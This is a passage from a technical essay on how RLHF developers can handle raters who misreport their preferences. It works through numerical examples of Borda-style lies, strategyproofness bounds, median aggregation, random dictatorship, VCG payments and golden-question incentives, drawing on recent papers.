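A version of their construction with rounder numbers has eleven raters and three features. Ten raters put a weight of 1 on the first feature and nothing on the others, and the eleventh puts a weight of 1 on the second feature only. Answer $a$ has features (0.9, 0, 0) and answer $b$ has (0, 0.01, 0.99). Under honest reports, $a$ has a total value of 9 and $b$ has 0.01, so the policy chooses $a$ and the eleventh rater gets nothing. If the eleventh rater instead claims a weight of 10 on the third feature, which no rater cares about,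 the reported total for $b$ rises to 9.9 and the policy switches to $b$. The true total value falls from 9 to 0.01, and the eleventh rater gains 0.01. The other raters can lose almost everything even when the misreporting rater's gain is arbitrarily small.

The lie works only if the method treats one rater as caring ten times as much as anybody else. A rater can easily create that impression through comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the ten honest raters pick $a$ over $b$ only about 71% of the time, because the two answers are not very far apart for them. The liar picks $b$ every time, which under the formula implies an enormous preference. A developer could defeat the lie by rescaling everyone's weights to the same size, which would leave the liar's 0.99 against the honest raters' 9, but this would also remove any real differences in how much people care.

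Most developers pool all comparisons into one fit and do not estimate each rater's weights. On this pair of answers, a lie has much less effect under pooling. Answer $a$ wins 69% of the pooled comparisons if the eleventh rater is honest and 65% if that rater lies, because each comparison counts once however sure the rater seems. So the ruin result is strong evidence against methods that fit one reward per rater and add the rewards without limiting their size. Ordinary pooled training has a smaller problem, which comes from its resemblance to a Borda count.

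### The price of ruling lies out

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with $k$ raters reaches at most $1/k$ of the social welfare of the best policy. More data does not raise this limit, because it holds even if the developer knows every rater's reported weights perfectly.

The proof turns an election into a training problem. It uses one prompt with $m$ possible answers and gives each answer its own feature, so a rater's weights are the values they put on the answers. A voter's favourite gets weight 1, their second choice gets $1-\delta$ for some tiny $\delta$, and each lower answer, in place $j$, gets $\delta(m-j)$. These weights preserve every voter's ranking, so if no rater can gain by lying to the training method, no voter can gain by lying in the election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a method either always follows one rater's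 favourite or never picks an answer outside a fixed pair.

Both can go badly. Here are four raters and four answers, with $\delta = 0.01$:

| Answer | Value to rater 1 | Value to each of raters 2, 3 and 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.99 | 1 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| D | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the method always follows rater 1, it picks A, for an average of 0.25. B would have averaged nearly 1, and rater 1 would have been almost as satisfied. If the method only picks from a fixed pair, say A and B, it can face raters who all rank C and D at the top and consider A and B almost worthless.

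A method that picks a rater at random and follows that rater's favourite is strategyproof and averages 0.81 in the table, but it can do much worse. Suppose each of the four raters has a different favourite that the other three value at almost nothing, and all four value one compromise answer at 0.99. The method always picks one of the favourites, for an average of about 0.25, and never the compromise. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a case like this to extend their bound to randomised methods.

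The worst case assumes the least favourable raters and answers that anyone could construct, and ordinary cases can be far milder. In the two-rater example, following rater 1 alone gives 3/8 where the best policy gives 1/2, a 25% loss, and following rater 2 alone loses nothing. In the medical example, letting rater 3 decide gives an answer with an average of 14.67 instead of 15. If the raters agree, following any one of them loses nothing. The factor of $k$ appears only when the deciding rater's favourite is nearly worthless to everybody else and some other answer is almost as good to that rater.

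The phrase "$k$ times worse" is also meaningful only if the values have a true zero, which comparisons cannot establish. If 10 is added to every value in the table, A averages 10.25 and B 11, so A looks only 7% worse, although the gap is still about 0.75. Kleine Buening and colleagues also state their result as a gap of at least $(k-1)/k$ when each rater's values run from 0 to 1, and that version is safer to rely on.

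The proof also assumes that there are at least three answers and that raters might hold any ranking of them; otherwise, the bound can fail. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also uses linear rewards, but raters report their weights directly and the model chooses between two given options each time. Taking a majority vote on each choice is strategyproof. A chatbot can give far more than two answers, though raters probably don't hold every conceivable ranking of them. Kleine Buening and colleagues' own remedy is approximately strategyproof, but it also relies on an extra assumption about which policies are possible.

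### Strategists, saboteurs and coin flippers

A strategic rater lies to get a policy they prefer and would stop if lying didn't help, whereas a saboteur wants to spoil the result and doesn't need to gain anything. The contractor who told Cox they sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose might be a saboteur, depending on their reason.

Researchers usually study sabotage as corrupted data. They assume that someone has tampered with up to a certain fraction of the comparisons, and look for training methods that tolerate it. For example, *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin et al., 2024) presents a method that made the learned reward more robust to several kinds of disturbance in the preference data. Treating sabotage as corrupted data requires no assumption about motive, but the bad data must be a limited share of the total. It offers no protection if every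 rater slightly distorts every report.

The strategic approach allows any number of raters to lie, but it requires knowing what they want. A strategyproof rule ensures that raters can't gain by lying, but it doesn't protect against raters who lie for other reasons. For example, always following one rater's favourite is strategyproof, but if that rater is a saboteur, the policy gives whatever answer they consider most harmful.

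Careless raters do a different kind of damage. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, a rater gives a comparison proper thought with probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin. If a careful rater would pick answer A with probability $p$, this rater picks it with probability

$$\eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the rater picks A 70% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives A a lead of 0.85, down from 2.20 with full attention. As long as $\eta > 0$, coin flips alone never reverse the order on average. By contrast, a strategic rater tries to reverse it, and has most reason to do so on close pairs, where one report can decide the outcome.

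Carelessness can also be strategic. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the rater a utility equal to the value of the pay minus the disutility of effort. The company can't see the effort, so a rater who earns the same either way will put in little. This rater has no interest in what the model ends up doing. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan) lets a rater choose both how much effort to put in and whether to report truthfully.

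The distinction between careless and strategic raters matters when a developer checks their work. One check in *How Humans Help LLMs* is to repeat some comparisons unannounced. If an attentive rater always repeats the same choice, a rater with $\eta = 0.5$ repeats it 75% of the time, and the developer can detect the random answers. A strategic rater who consistently reports the same false preference would pass this check, perhaps more easily than an honest rater who finds the pair hard to decide. Expert review of the labels is not much better, even at catching careless raters, because honest people disagree about close pairs. On three of the four datasets in the paper, an expert would need to check between 100 and 500 comparisons per rater to tell full attention from partial attention with reasonable confidence, even under ideal conditions.

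A label can be wrong even when the rater is honest and diligent. Fujisawa and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, found substantial noise in Anthropic's comparisons and got better-aligned models by removing the labels that their method flagged as wrong. They treat these labels as mistakes, and their method works without a model of how the mistakes arose.

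*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists ideology and the way a platform picks its contractors as influences on the data, along with inattention and strategy. Neither of the first two requires misreporting. A company that hires mostly raters with strong political views can tilt the policy even if they all report those views honestly.

All five models in the table of motives assume that the rater has a true view to report or hide. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding any real opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. Such a rater may have no true weights to compare the reported ones with, in which case the definition of a misreport doesn't apply.

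## The case for limiting a rater's influence, and the case for charging for it

A developer who expects raters to lie can choose an aggregation rule under which raters gain little by lying. Alternatively, the developer can keep the rule that serves raters best on average and charge each rater for the harm their report does to the others.

### Why exaggeration doesn't move a median

A rater who exaggerates can move an average towards their own view, but not a median. The three raters gave the full medical answer 3, 5 and 9 for harmlessness, so the median is 5. Rater 1, who thinks the score should be 3, can change the median only by reporting more than 5, which moves it further from 3. Rater 3, who thinks it should be 9, can change it only by reporting less than 5, which moves it further from 9. Rater 2 already has the result they want.

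This works only if each rater has a favorite value and likes other values less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied voting schemes in which each person reports only their favorite value. He showed that if such a scheme is strategyproof, treats voters alike and never picks a value when everyone would prefer another, it must take the median of the voters' ballots and some fixed ballots that the designer adds.

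The fixed ballots let a developer build in caution. With two fixed ballots of 0, the reports become 0, 0, 3, 5 and 9, and the median is 3, the lowest real score. The most cautious rater then decides the result, and nobody gains by exaggerating. With two fixed ballots of 4, the result is 4 unless all three raters score above 4 or all three score below it.

### When raters compete to be the median

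The guarantee fails in Hao and Duan's model, where raters want the developer to adopt their own report. An honest rater with an unusual opinion has no chance of being the median, but has some chance if they report what they expect the others to report, so the raters converge on a common number. Once they all give the same number, each is equally likely to be picked, and a rater who alone switches to a different number has no chance of being picked.

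Their remedy is to average the reports and update each rater's weight after every round:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t\left(1 - \alpha\,\overline{(q - o)^2}\right)$$

Here $q$ is the probability the rater gave that one answer is better, $o$ is 1 if customers then preferred that answer and 0 otherwise, and the bar averages over the round's prompts. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast inaccurate raters lose weight. A rater who believes the probability is $p$ expects a squared error of $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is smallest at $q = p$. If the rater believes the probability is 0.7, the expected error is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.30 for a report of 1.

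Over many rounds, the developer's average error approaches that of the best single rater. Neither plain averaging nor the median guarantees this. The simulations generated both the raters' opinions and the customers' verdicts at random, so the results check the mathematics but provide little evidence about people.

### A median of fitted weights

Raters who give comparisons don't report a number whose median a developer could take. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore take the median of weights inferred from the comparisons. Their algorithm is called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the list of weights that makes a rater's choices as probable as possible. The algorithm has five steps:

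1. Fit a separate list of Bradley–Terry weights $\hat\theta_i$ to each rater's comparisons.
2. Around each fit, mark out the region $C_i$ of weights that the comparisons can't rule out. The region shrinks as the rater judges more pairs.
3. Pick one list of weights from every rater's region and take the median on each feature separately. All the medians that such picks can produce form a set $\mathscr{C}$.
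4. Score each possible policy by its average reward under the least favorable member of that set:

$$\underline{W}(\pi) = \min_{\theta \in \mathscr{C}}\; \mathbb{E}_s\left[\theta \cdot \phi(s, \pi(s))\right]$$

5. Return the policy with the highest such score.

The fourth, pessimistic step keeps the policy away from answers that look good only because the raters saw too few like them.

If a third rater joins the earlier two-rater example, using the median keeps rater 1's lie from changing which answer wins. Rater 1 has weights (1, 0), rater 2 has (0, 1) and the new rater has (1/2, 1/2). With plenty of data, both the average and the median of the honest weights are (1/2, 1/2), which favor the balanced answer $a$ by 1/2 to 3/8. When rater 1 claims (1, −1), the average becomes (1/2, 1/6) and answer $b$ wins by 3/8 to 1/3, but the median doesn't change.

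This protection holds in general only if the developer can raise or lower each feature's average level independently of the others, so that the achievable combinations form a box. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. Training becomes a separate majority vote on each feature, and a rater who lies about a feature can only help the side they oppose. This is a strong assumption for attributes that conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

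With limited data the fitted weights contain errors, and those errors can make a lie pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, rater $i$ gains no more than

$$\text{const}\cdot \kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of raters and $n$ the number of comparisons per rater. The coverage number $\kappa_i$ is large if some possible policy relies on features that the rater's comparisons barely tested. Guarantees for honest raters usually need good coverage of the best policy only. This one needs it for every policy, because a liar could steer training towards any of them. Raters can't influence $\kappa_i$, which depends on the pairs they see and not on how they label them.

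The square root is small if there are few features. With 100 raters, $\delta = 0.05$, ten features and 1,000 comparisons per rater, it is 0.13, and quadrupling the comparisons halves it. If the features are instead the 4,096 numbers in the final layer of a mid-sized language model, it is 2.0, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 410,000 comparisons from each rater. In the public dataset of summary comparisons that Park and colleagues used for other experiments, the fifth-busiest rater supplied 5,373. The constant and $\kappa_i$ loosen the bound further, so the guarantee is meaningful only for a reward built on a short list of features.

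A second bound limits how far the trained policy falls short of the best achievable social welfare:

$$\text{const}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; \text{const}\cdot k\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i \kappa_i^*$$

Here $\kappa_i^*$ measures coverage of the best policy only. The bound holds for honest raters and for those who play any strategy that is never worse for them than any other. Its first part is the loss from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second part grows with the number of raters, so a developer who doubles them needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep it constant. With 100 raters, ten features and 5,373 comparisons per rater, the second factor is about 5.7 before multiplying by the constant. The true loss may be far smaller, since the bound is only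 an upper limit.

The first part also relies on the raters' median weight settling near their average weight. This holds if opinions are spread evenly around the average but can fail if they are lopsided. Suppose six of ten raters put a weight of 0.1 on some feature, the other four put −1 on it, and the policy can set it anywhere from −1 to 1. The median weight is 0.1, so the policy sets the feature to 1, which gives an average value of −0.34, whereas setting it to −1 would give +0.34. Adding raters in the same proportions does not reduce the loss.

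### One vote per question

Wojtowicz and colleagues obtain exact strategyproofness by ignoring how strongly raters feel. In their model, each question has two answers, and a rater's welfare is the sum of their gains and losses across questions. The developer records only which answer each rater prefers and decides each question by a rule, such as majority vote, under which an extra vote never hurts the answer it supports. Raters therefore have no way to exaggerate, and a false vote can never help the answer they prefer.

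Another qualifying rule gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the vote. If 60% of raters prefer the full answer to the careful one, the model gives the full answer 60% of the time. On average, this has the same effect as picking a rater at random and giving the answer they prefer, so theorists call it a random dictatorship.

Running such a lottery literally would require a separate model for every rater. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can usually replace them all. They summarize a model with weights $\theta$ by its impact:

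$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[x_z\left(\sigma(x_z\cdot\theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

For each question $z$, $x_z$ is the difference between the two answers' features, and $\sigma(x_z \cdot \theta)$ is the probability that the model gives the first answer. A rater with weights $\theta_n$ gets welfare $\theta_n \cdot \psi$ relative to a model that flips a coin, where $\psi$ is the model's impact, so two models with the same impact are equally good for every rater. The average of the raters' ideal impacts is the impact of a single model, or the limit of the impacts of a sequence of models, so the developer can train towards it directly.

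Ordinary RLHF is closer to this than its reputation suggests. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model fitted to pooled comparisons has the same impact as one that answers each question by sampling a rater's choice, provided the training questions resemble those in deployment. If raters always pick the answer they prefer, the method is strategyproof. Real raters are inconsistent, so they can exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently than they otherwise would. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater who favors an answer by 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. Picking it every time puts the rater ten times as far from an even split. To reconcile their result with the manipulation that Kleine Buening and colleagues found, Wojtowicz and colleagues explain that raters can gain by faking the strength of a preference but not its direction. The Borda-count lie does reverse a preference,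 but it works because training in that example looks for one winner among three answers, so ranking a rival lower helps the rater's favorite.

Ignoring how strongly raters prefer an answer can leave the group worse off. Suppose nine raters each prefer answer A by 0.01 and a tenth prefers B by 1. Always giving B would make the group better off than a coin flip by 0.455 in total. Random dictatorship, which follows one rater chosen at random, gives A 90% of the time and leaves the group 0.364 worse off than the coin flip. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such losses have no limit in the worst case.

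Their results are milder when they compare the rules on people's actual choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the last from 2,387 raters. Random dictatorship lost only a fraction of the best possible welfare, because small groups with intense preferences rarely faced large groups with weak opposing ones. On the chatbot answers, random dictatorship still left some raters worse off than a coin flip would, as did the welfare-maximizing rule and ordinary RLHF. All these results assume that preferences are linear in known features. The developer must also announce each rater's chance of selection in advance.

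### Shares estimated from pooled comparisons

With more than two answers, random dictatorship requires knowing each rater's favorite, and pooled comparisons don't reveal it. If half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. The pooled comparisons are identical in the two cases, but the favorites are A and C in the first and B and C in the second.

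Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, work with an upper limit on each answer's share of favorites. A rater whose favorite is A picks A in every comparison, so A's share of favorites can't exceed its worst result against any rival. Call that worst result $u_A$. The policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to its limit:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

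Among the ten raters in the medicine example, the full answer wins 60% of votes against each rival. The careful answer wins 40% in its worst matchup, and the refusal wins 10% in its worst. These three figures add up to 110%, and dividing each by that total gives the policy's probabilities, which are 54.5% for the full answer, 36.4% for the careful answer and 9.1% for the refusal. The true shares of raters who favor each answer are 60%, 30% and 10%.

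The rater who wants the refusal can gain a little here. By falsely ranking the full answer above the careful one, this rater lowers the careful answer's worst result to 30%, and the refusal's probability rises to 10%. Kim and colleagues prove that this is the most a lie could achieve. If a group makes up a share $w$ of the raters, no lie can push its favorite above

$$\frac{u}{u + 1 - w} \;\le\; \frac{1+w}{2}$$

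With $u = w = 0.1$, the left side is 10%. The right side, which holds whatever the comparisons look like, is 55%, a weak limit on a tenth of the raters. The bound caps how over-represented a group can become, but it doesn't make the rule strategyproof, because members may still prefer to lie.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. When a single group lied about its preferences, the probability of its favorite rose by 0.061 on average under RLHF, and by less than 0.001 under a version of their method that moderately favors popular answers. The purely proportional version was fairer than RLHF but its choice was less popular. Raters preferred it to a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF's choice.

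### Charging raters for their effect on others

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, in their linear setting, every strategyproof method without payments amounts to offering each rater a menu of models, determined by the other raters' reports, and deploying that rater's favorite. The developer protects the other raters by leaving some models off the menu. With payments, the developer can offer every model and charge the rater according to how much the choice would hurt the others.

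The best-known price is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, or VCG, named after three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973. The developer picks the outcome $x^*$ with the highest total reported value and charges each rater $i$ the amount the others lose because $i$ took part:

$$c_i = \max_x \sum_{j\ne i} v_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(x^*)$$

In the original medical example, the raters' sums are 12, 13 and 19 for the full answer and 13, 17 and 15 for the careful answer, so the careful answer wins by 45 to 44. Without rater 2, the full answer would have won by 31 to 28. If one point is worth one dollar to every rater, rater 2 therefore pays \$3, which is less than the \$4 by which this rater prefers the careful answer. The other two pay nothing, because the careful answer would still win or tie without either one of them.

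Rater 3 can still reverse the result by falsely rating the careful answer's helpfulness 4 instead of 6, and the reversal is worth \$4 to rater 3. But the other two raters value the careful answer at 30 and the full answer at 25, so rater 3 now owes \$5 and ends up \$1 worse off.

The argument holds for any numbers. The value a rater gets from an outcome, minus the charge, equals the total value to everyone minus an amount the rater can't affect. Each rater therefore wants the outcome with the highest true total, and an honest report lets the developer find it.

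Park and colleagues apply this to raters who divide probability between answers. They use it to defend against false reports such as (13/15, 2/15), which moved the pooled opinion exactly to one rater's own view of (0.6, 0.4).

The charge has to suit the pooling rule. The rule in that example, which keeps the lowest probability for each answer, is the extreme member of a family, and Park and colleagues match the members with measures of distance that the rules minimize. For the geometric average, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the pooled opinion $p$ and a rater's opinion $P_i$:

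$$d_i = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{P_i(a)}$$

Suppose the first rater believes two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and three others believe the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. If everyone reports honestly, the pooled probability of the first answer is 28%. The pooled result is then 0.21 away from the first rater's view, and that rater pays 0.06 for pulling it away from the others. The total loss is 0.26 (the figures don't add exactly because of rounding). To bring the pooled probability to 60%, the first rater would have to report 99.7%. The distance would fall to zero, but the charge would rise to 1.15.

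The example assumes that each unit of distance is as bad for every rater as losing one unit of money. A rater who cares ten times as much loses 2.14 by being honest and 1.15 by lying, so that rater does better by lying. The developer would have to ask how much each rater cares and use the answers in both the pooling and the charge.

### Why honesty loses when reports are free

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that trains one model for several groups of customers, such as hospitals with different specialities that share the cost. Each group reports its size and a reward model. Training maximizes the groups' total value, weighted by size, minus a penalty for differing from the starting model.

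They prove that, without payments, a group that values at least two answers differently and every answer above zero can do better than honesty by marking down its least favorite answer, whatever the others report. If the group values its least favorite at zero, the proof needs a smooth, strongly convex penalty and a further technical condition, which they argue almost always holds. Both results assume that training finds the exact optimum, that the trained model gives every answer some probability, that rewards are never negative, and that each group's rewards are scaled to the same maximum or the same sum. Honesty is sure to be optimal only for a group that values all answers equally.

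An invented example shows the effect. The starting model gives answers A, B and C a third of the time each, and the two groups are the same size. Group 1 values A, B and C at 1, 0.6 and 0.2, and group 2 values them at 0.2, 0.4 and 1. Training applies the exponential rule from the first section, with $\beta = 5$, to the sum of the two groups' reports. Group 1 considers reporting 0 for C instead of 0.2.

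| | Group 1 honest | Group 1 lies |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model gives A, B, C | 42%, 16%, 42% | 58%, 21%, 21% |
| Value to group 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Value to group 2 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Charge to group 1 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Group 1's value minus its charge | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The rater gains by lying as long as reports are free. The last two rows apply Sun and colleagues' version of the VCG payment, which counts the penalty for drifting as a loss to the other raters. With this payment, the rater does better by being honest.

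Computing the charge exactly requires retraining the model once without each group. Sun and colleagues suggest either approximating those extra runs with checkpoints saved during the main one, which weakens the guarantee, or stopping them early, which preserves the guarantee but can produce negative charges. If no reward-model score is off by more than $\varepsilon$, a group of size $w$ gains at most $2w\varepsilon$ by misreporting. The method does not extend to rules such as MaxMin-RLHF, whose objective isn't a sum over groups.

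They also tested it with Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, and two simulated groups, one wanting harmless answers and the other funny ones. Without the charge, a group did better by inflating its size or by subtracting some of the other group's reward from its own report. With the charge, honesty was best in every setting they tried. They tested only these two kinds of lie, chose among a fixed set of blended models, and used reward models in place of people.

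### Paying for effort

Raters who care only about their pay need a reason to make an effort. In the golden-questions model of Liu and colleagues, the company hides test questions with known answers among the ordinary ones, uses them to estimate the rater's effort, and pays a bonus if the estimate clears a threshold.

More test questions should make the bonus depend less on luck. If effort were fixed, the chance of a wrong verdict would fall exponentially with the number of questions, but a strategic rater responds to a more precise test by easing off until they only just pass. Liu and colleagues prove that, if the company is to get the effort it wants, the variance of the pass-or-fail result falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\ln n}$. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 cuts it about fourteenfold.

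Good test questions have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. Liu and colleagues find them by choosing the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain. For the most certain tenth of pairs, the model agreed with human labels more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they checked. They recruited 90 raters on Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Some saw these hidden questions, and others saw obvious checks such as an instruction to select the first option. The hidden questions were better at separating accurate raters from inaccurate ones. The experiment doesn't establish that a bonus makes people work harder.

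Test questions don't catch strategic raters, who can answer the clear cases honestly and lie on the contested ones. A company could instead pay raters for agreeing with each other, which requires no known answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* traces such schemes, called peer prediction, to the mid-2000s. The simplest version, which pays for matching another rater's choice, rewards conformity. If the other raters are honest, a rater with a view held by 30% of raters matches a random colleague 30% of the time by being honest and 70% of the time by following the majority. Raters who all pick the first answer without reading match every time. Manyika and colleagues propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement that should prevent this last problem and reward both effort and honesty, but in 2025 they hoped to prove that it does and had not yet done so.

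### Can a developer charge its raters?

Kleine Buening and colleagues reject payment schemes as often impractical, and Hao and Duan point to the complicated billing. Park and colleagues reply that a government agency regulating large models could tax raters, and that a company such as OpenAI could adjust their pay. Adjusting pay is easier than it sounds, because a developer can add any amount that doesn't depend on a rater's own report without changing the rater's incentives. In the medical example, each rater could receive \$10 minus their charge, so rater 2 would take home \$7 and no rater would have to hand over money.

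Deductions suit raters who will be affected by the model. Sun and colleagues' hospitals are paying customers, so it is normal for their bill to depend on their demands. A contractor who rates answers for a living and never uses the model values every outcome at zero. Under a VCG charge, that contractor's safest report is indifference, which never changes the result and so never incurs a charge. Rater 2 lost \$3 for tipping the decision towards the safer answer, and a rater who was the only one to notice a lethal dose could lose more. Developers who want a contractor's judgement have to pay for it, as in Liu and colleagues' model.

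Charges also fail when raters collude. If two raters both claim that the full answer is worth \$1,000 to them, it wins even if either one's report is removed, so neither pays anything. A median is less vulnerable, because two liars among a hundred can barely move it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without payments, exact strategyproofness can sacrifice nearly all the welfare in the worst case. The proportional rules also let minority opinions shape the model's replies. If 5% of raters want the lethal dose included, random dictatorship gives the dose in 5% of replies to that question. Kim and colleagues' rule gives some probability to any answer unless every rater prefers the same alternative. A welfare-maximizing rule with charges could reject the dose every time, but a developer using the proportional rules would have to remove it before counting the votes.

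## Do ratings differ from the ballots voting theory assumes?

Random dictatorship, the Borda result and the proof that ensuring honesty can mean losing nearly all the welfare all treat raters as voters. In voting theory, a ballot is one voter's ranking of a fixed, finite list of outcomes. Every voter ranks the whole list, and a rule picks one outcome from it that applies to everyone.

A contractor who rates a sampled answer 3 out of 10 for harmlessness differs from a voter ranking candidates. The answer is one of countless possible ones, few other raters will see it, and the contractor may never use the model. The contractor also reports a degree of harmlessness, whereas a ranking gives only an order. Each difference could make a theorem about voting inapplicable or only change its form. The theorems that matter most here are Arrow's, on combining rankings, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem,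 on misreporting preferences.

### Most answers go unseen

Dai and Fleisig (2024) describe the differences in detail in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a reward model has to score any answer to any prompt, so they treat every prompt-answer pair as a candidate. Raters see a small sample of these pairs, often for prompts the developer picked by hand, and different raters see different pairs.

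Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg extended the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in 1990 to cover infinitely many candidate outcomes. The theorem also applies when people report numbers instead of rankings, because Gibbard's 1973 proof covers any procedure in which people choose from a set of possible reports.

Raters can still gain by lying when each sees very few answers. The lie from the Borda example works even if thirty raters judge one pair of medicine answers each, ten to a pair, and split on each pair as the original ten did. Two raters who favor the full answer, but saw only the careful answer and the refusal, can make the full answer win by falsely picking the refusal.

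Those two raters would have to guess that a fuller answer was also a candidate. A rater who knows only the pair on the screen has no better guide than their own preference, so sparse data makes a precise lie harder to find, but a crude one is still possible. A rater who wants bolder answers everywhere can mark down the cautious answer in every pair, and the reward model will generalise from those choices to prompts the rater never saw, whereas a ballot in an election affects only the candidates on it.

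Generalisation also changes what a developer can require of a rule. Dai and Fleisig rewrite unanimity to cover unseen answers and raters, and add a margin $\varepsilon$. If everyone in the population values one answer above another by more than $\varepsilon$, the preferred answer's score must be higher by more than $\varepsilon$. Under this definition, some of the failures that Ge and colleagues found no longer count. In the example with four raters, three preferred the lower-scored answer by 0.01 and the fourth by 0.02, so the reversal is not a failure when the margin is 0.05.

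They also rewrite the requirement that an answer should come first if it beats every rival by majority, in a way that changes its meaning. Their version compares how much raters prefer each answer on average. In the earlier example of nine raters who prefer answer A by 0.01 and a tenth who prefers B by 1, the majority favors A, but the average preference favors B by 0.091. The new requirement therefore depends on comparing how strongly different raters feel, which the original did not.

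### When the output is a score

Dai and Fleisig argue that strategyproofness is less pressing when there are very many alternatives and the output is a scoring rule instead of a single winner. The argument is strongest for close contests. Suppose 100 raters split evenly between two answers and one rater switches sides. That switch decides the result under majority rule, but in a Bradley–Terry fit it opens a gap of only 0.04 between the scores. If the starting model gave each answer half the time and training uses $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives the favored answer 51% of the time.

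They support the claim with a 2023 result by Hardt and colleagues, who found that around 10% of evaluators must coordinate to change a simple yes-or-no classifier substantially. They also think poor incentives, incomplete instructions and ordinary bias may be more common problems than strategic misreporting. Wojtowicz and colleagues, who design strategyproof methods, concede that misreporting is not a major issue for present chatbots, but expect it to become one as algorithms make more consequential decisions.

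The protection a score gives depends on how hard the developer then optimises against it. The same switched vote raises the favored answer's probability from 50% to 55% when $\beta = 5$, and from 50% to 88% when $\beta = 50$. As $\beta$ grows, the policy concentrates on whichever answer has the highest score, so the scoring rule again works like an election with one winner.

The 10% figure is also less reassuring on narrow topics. Collusion by a tenth of all raters would involve many people, but the ratings relevant to one medicine may come from only a handful. Three raters scored each answer in HelpSteer2, so each supplied a third of its ratings. The reward model also learns from similar answers, which dilutes each rater's influence, but this helps least where similar answers are rare.

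### Training as a vote over policies

A rater who cares about the outcome doesn't care about the score for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore leave the score out of their proof, which turns an election into a training problem, and consider only what raters submit and which answer the trained policy gives. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then applies, so raters again have an incentive to lie.

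Halpern and colleagues also argue that the policy is what matters, since a reward model with good properties need not produce a policy that has them. Suppose the careful answer wins two thirds of the comparisons, but the starting model gave it only 1% of the time and the full answer otherwise. The trained model gives the careful answer 2% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 24% of the time with $\beta = 5$. The answer that wins the vote can remain rare, so raters have a stake in how often the policy gives each answer. The impossibility still holds in this setting, because Gibbard showed in 1978 that a strategyproof rule with random outcomes must be a lottery between rules that follow one voter and rules that choose from a fixed pair.

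The proof that translates training into voting uses linear rewards in which each answer has its own feature, so a rater's weights can put the answers in any order, as the theorem requires. With few features, most orders are impossible. For example, if two features describe ten answers, linear weights can produce at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings, so a theorem about voters who might hold any ranking no longer applies directly.

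Reward models built on large language models can represent far more rankings. With 4,096 features, weights can produce every ranking of up to 4,097 answers, unless some answers' features are exact mixtures of others'. Real people may not hold all those rankings, but the mathematical form of the reward doesn't rule them out.

Dropping the assumption that raters' rewards are linear wouldn't make honesty easier to secure. Raters could still have linear rewards, so a method that was strategyproof for all possible rewards would face the same limit. Linearity matters more for the positive results. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that classical theorems leave random dictatorship as the only strategyproof option when preferences are less restricted, whereas linear preferences allow a wider family of methods that includes majority voting on each question.

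The other assumption is that raters care what the trained model does. Dai and Fleisig's claim is safest for raters who don't care, such as contractors who will never use the model, because they have no preferences over policies to express. For raters who do care, the large number of possible answers and the use of a score make lying less effective and harder to plan, but they don't make honesty the best strategy.

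### Whether one rater's 7 equals another's

Pooled comparisons, like rankings, can hide how strongly raters feel. Suppose one rater values answer A 4 units more than answer B, and two others value B 1.05 units more than A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first rater picks A 98% of the time and the other two pick it 26% of the time, so A wins half of all comparisons. Three indifferent raters would produce the same result, so A and B get equal fitted scores in both cases, although the first group values A 0.63 units more than B on average.

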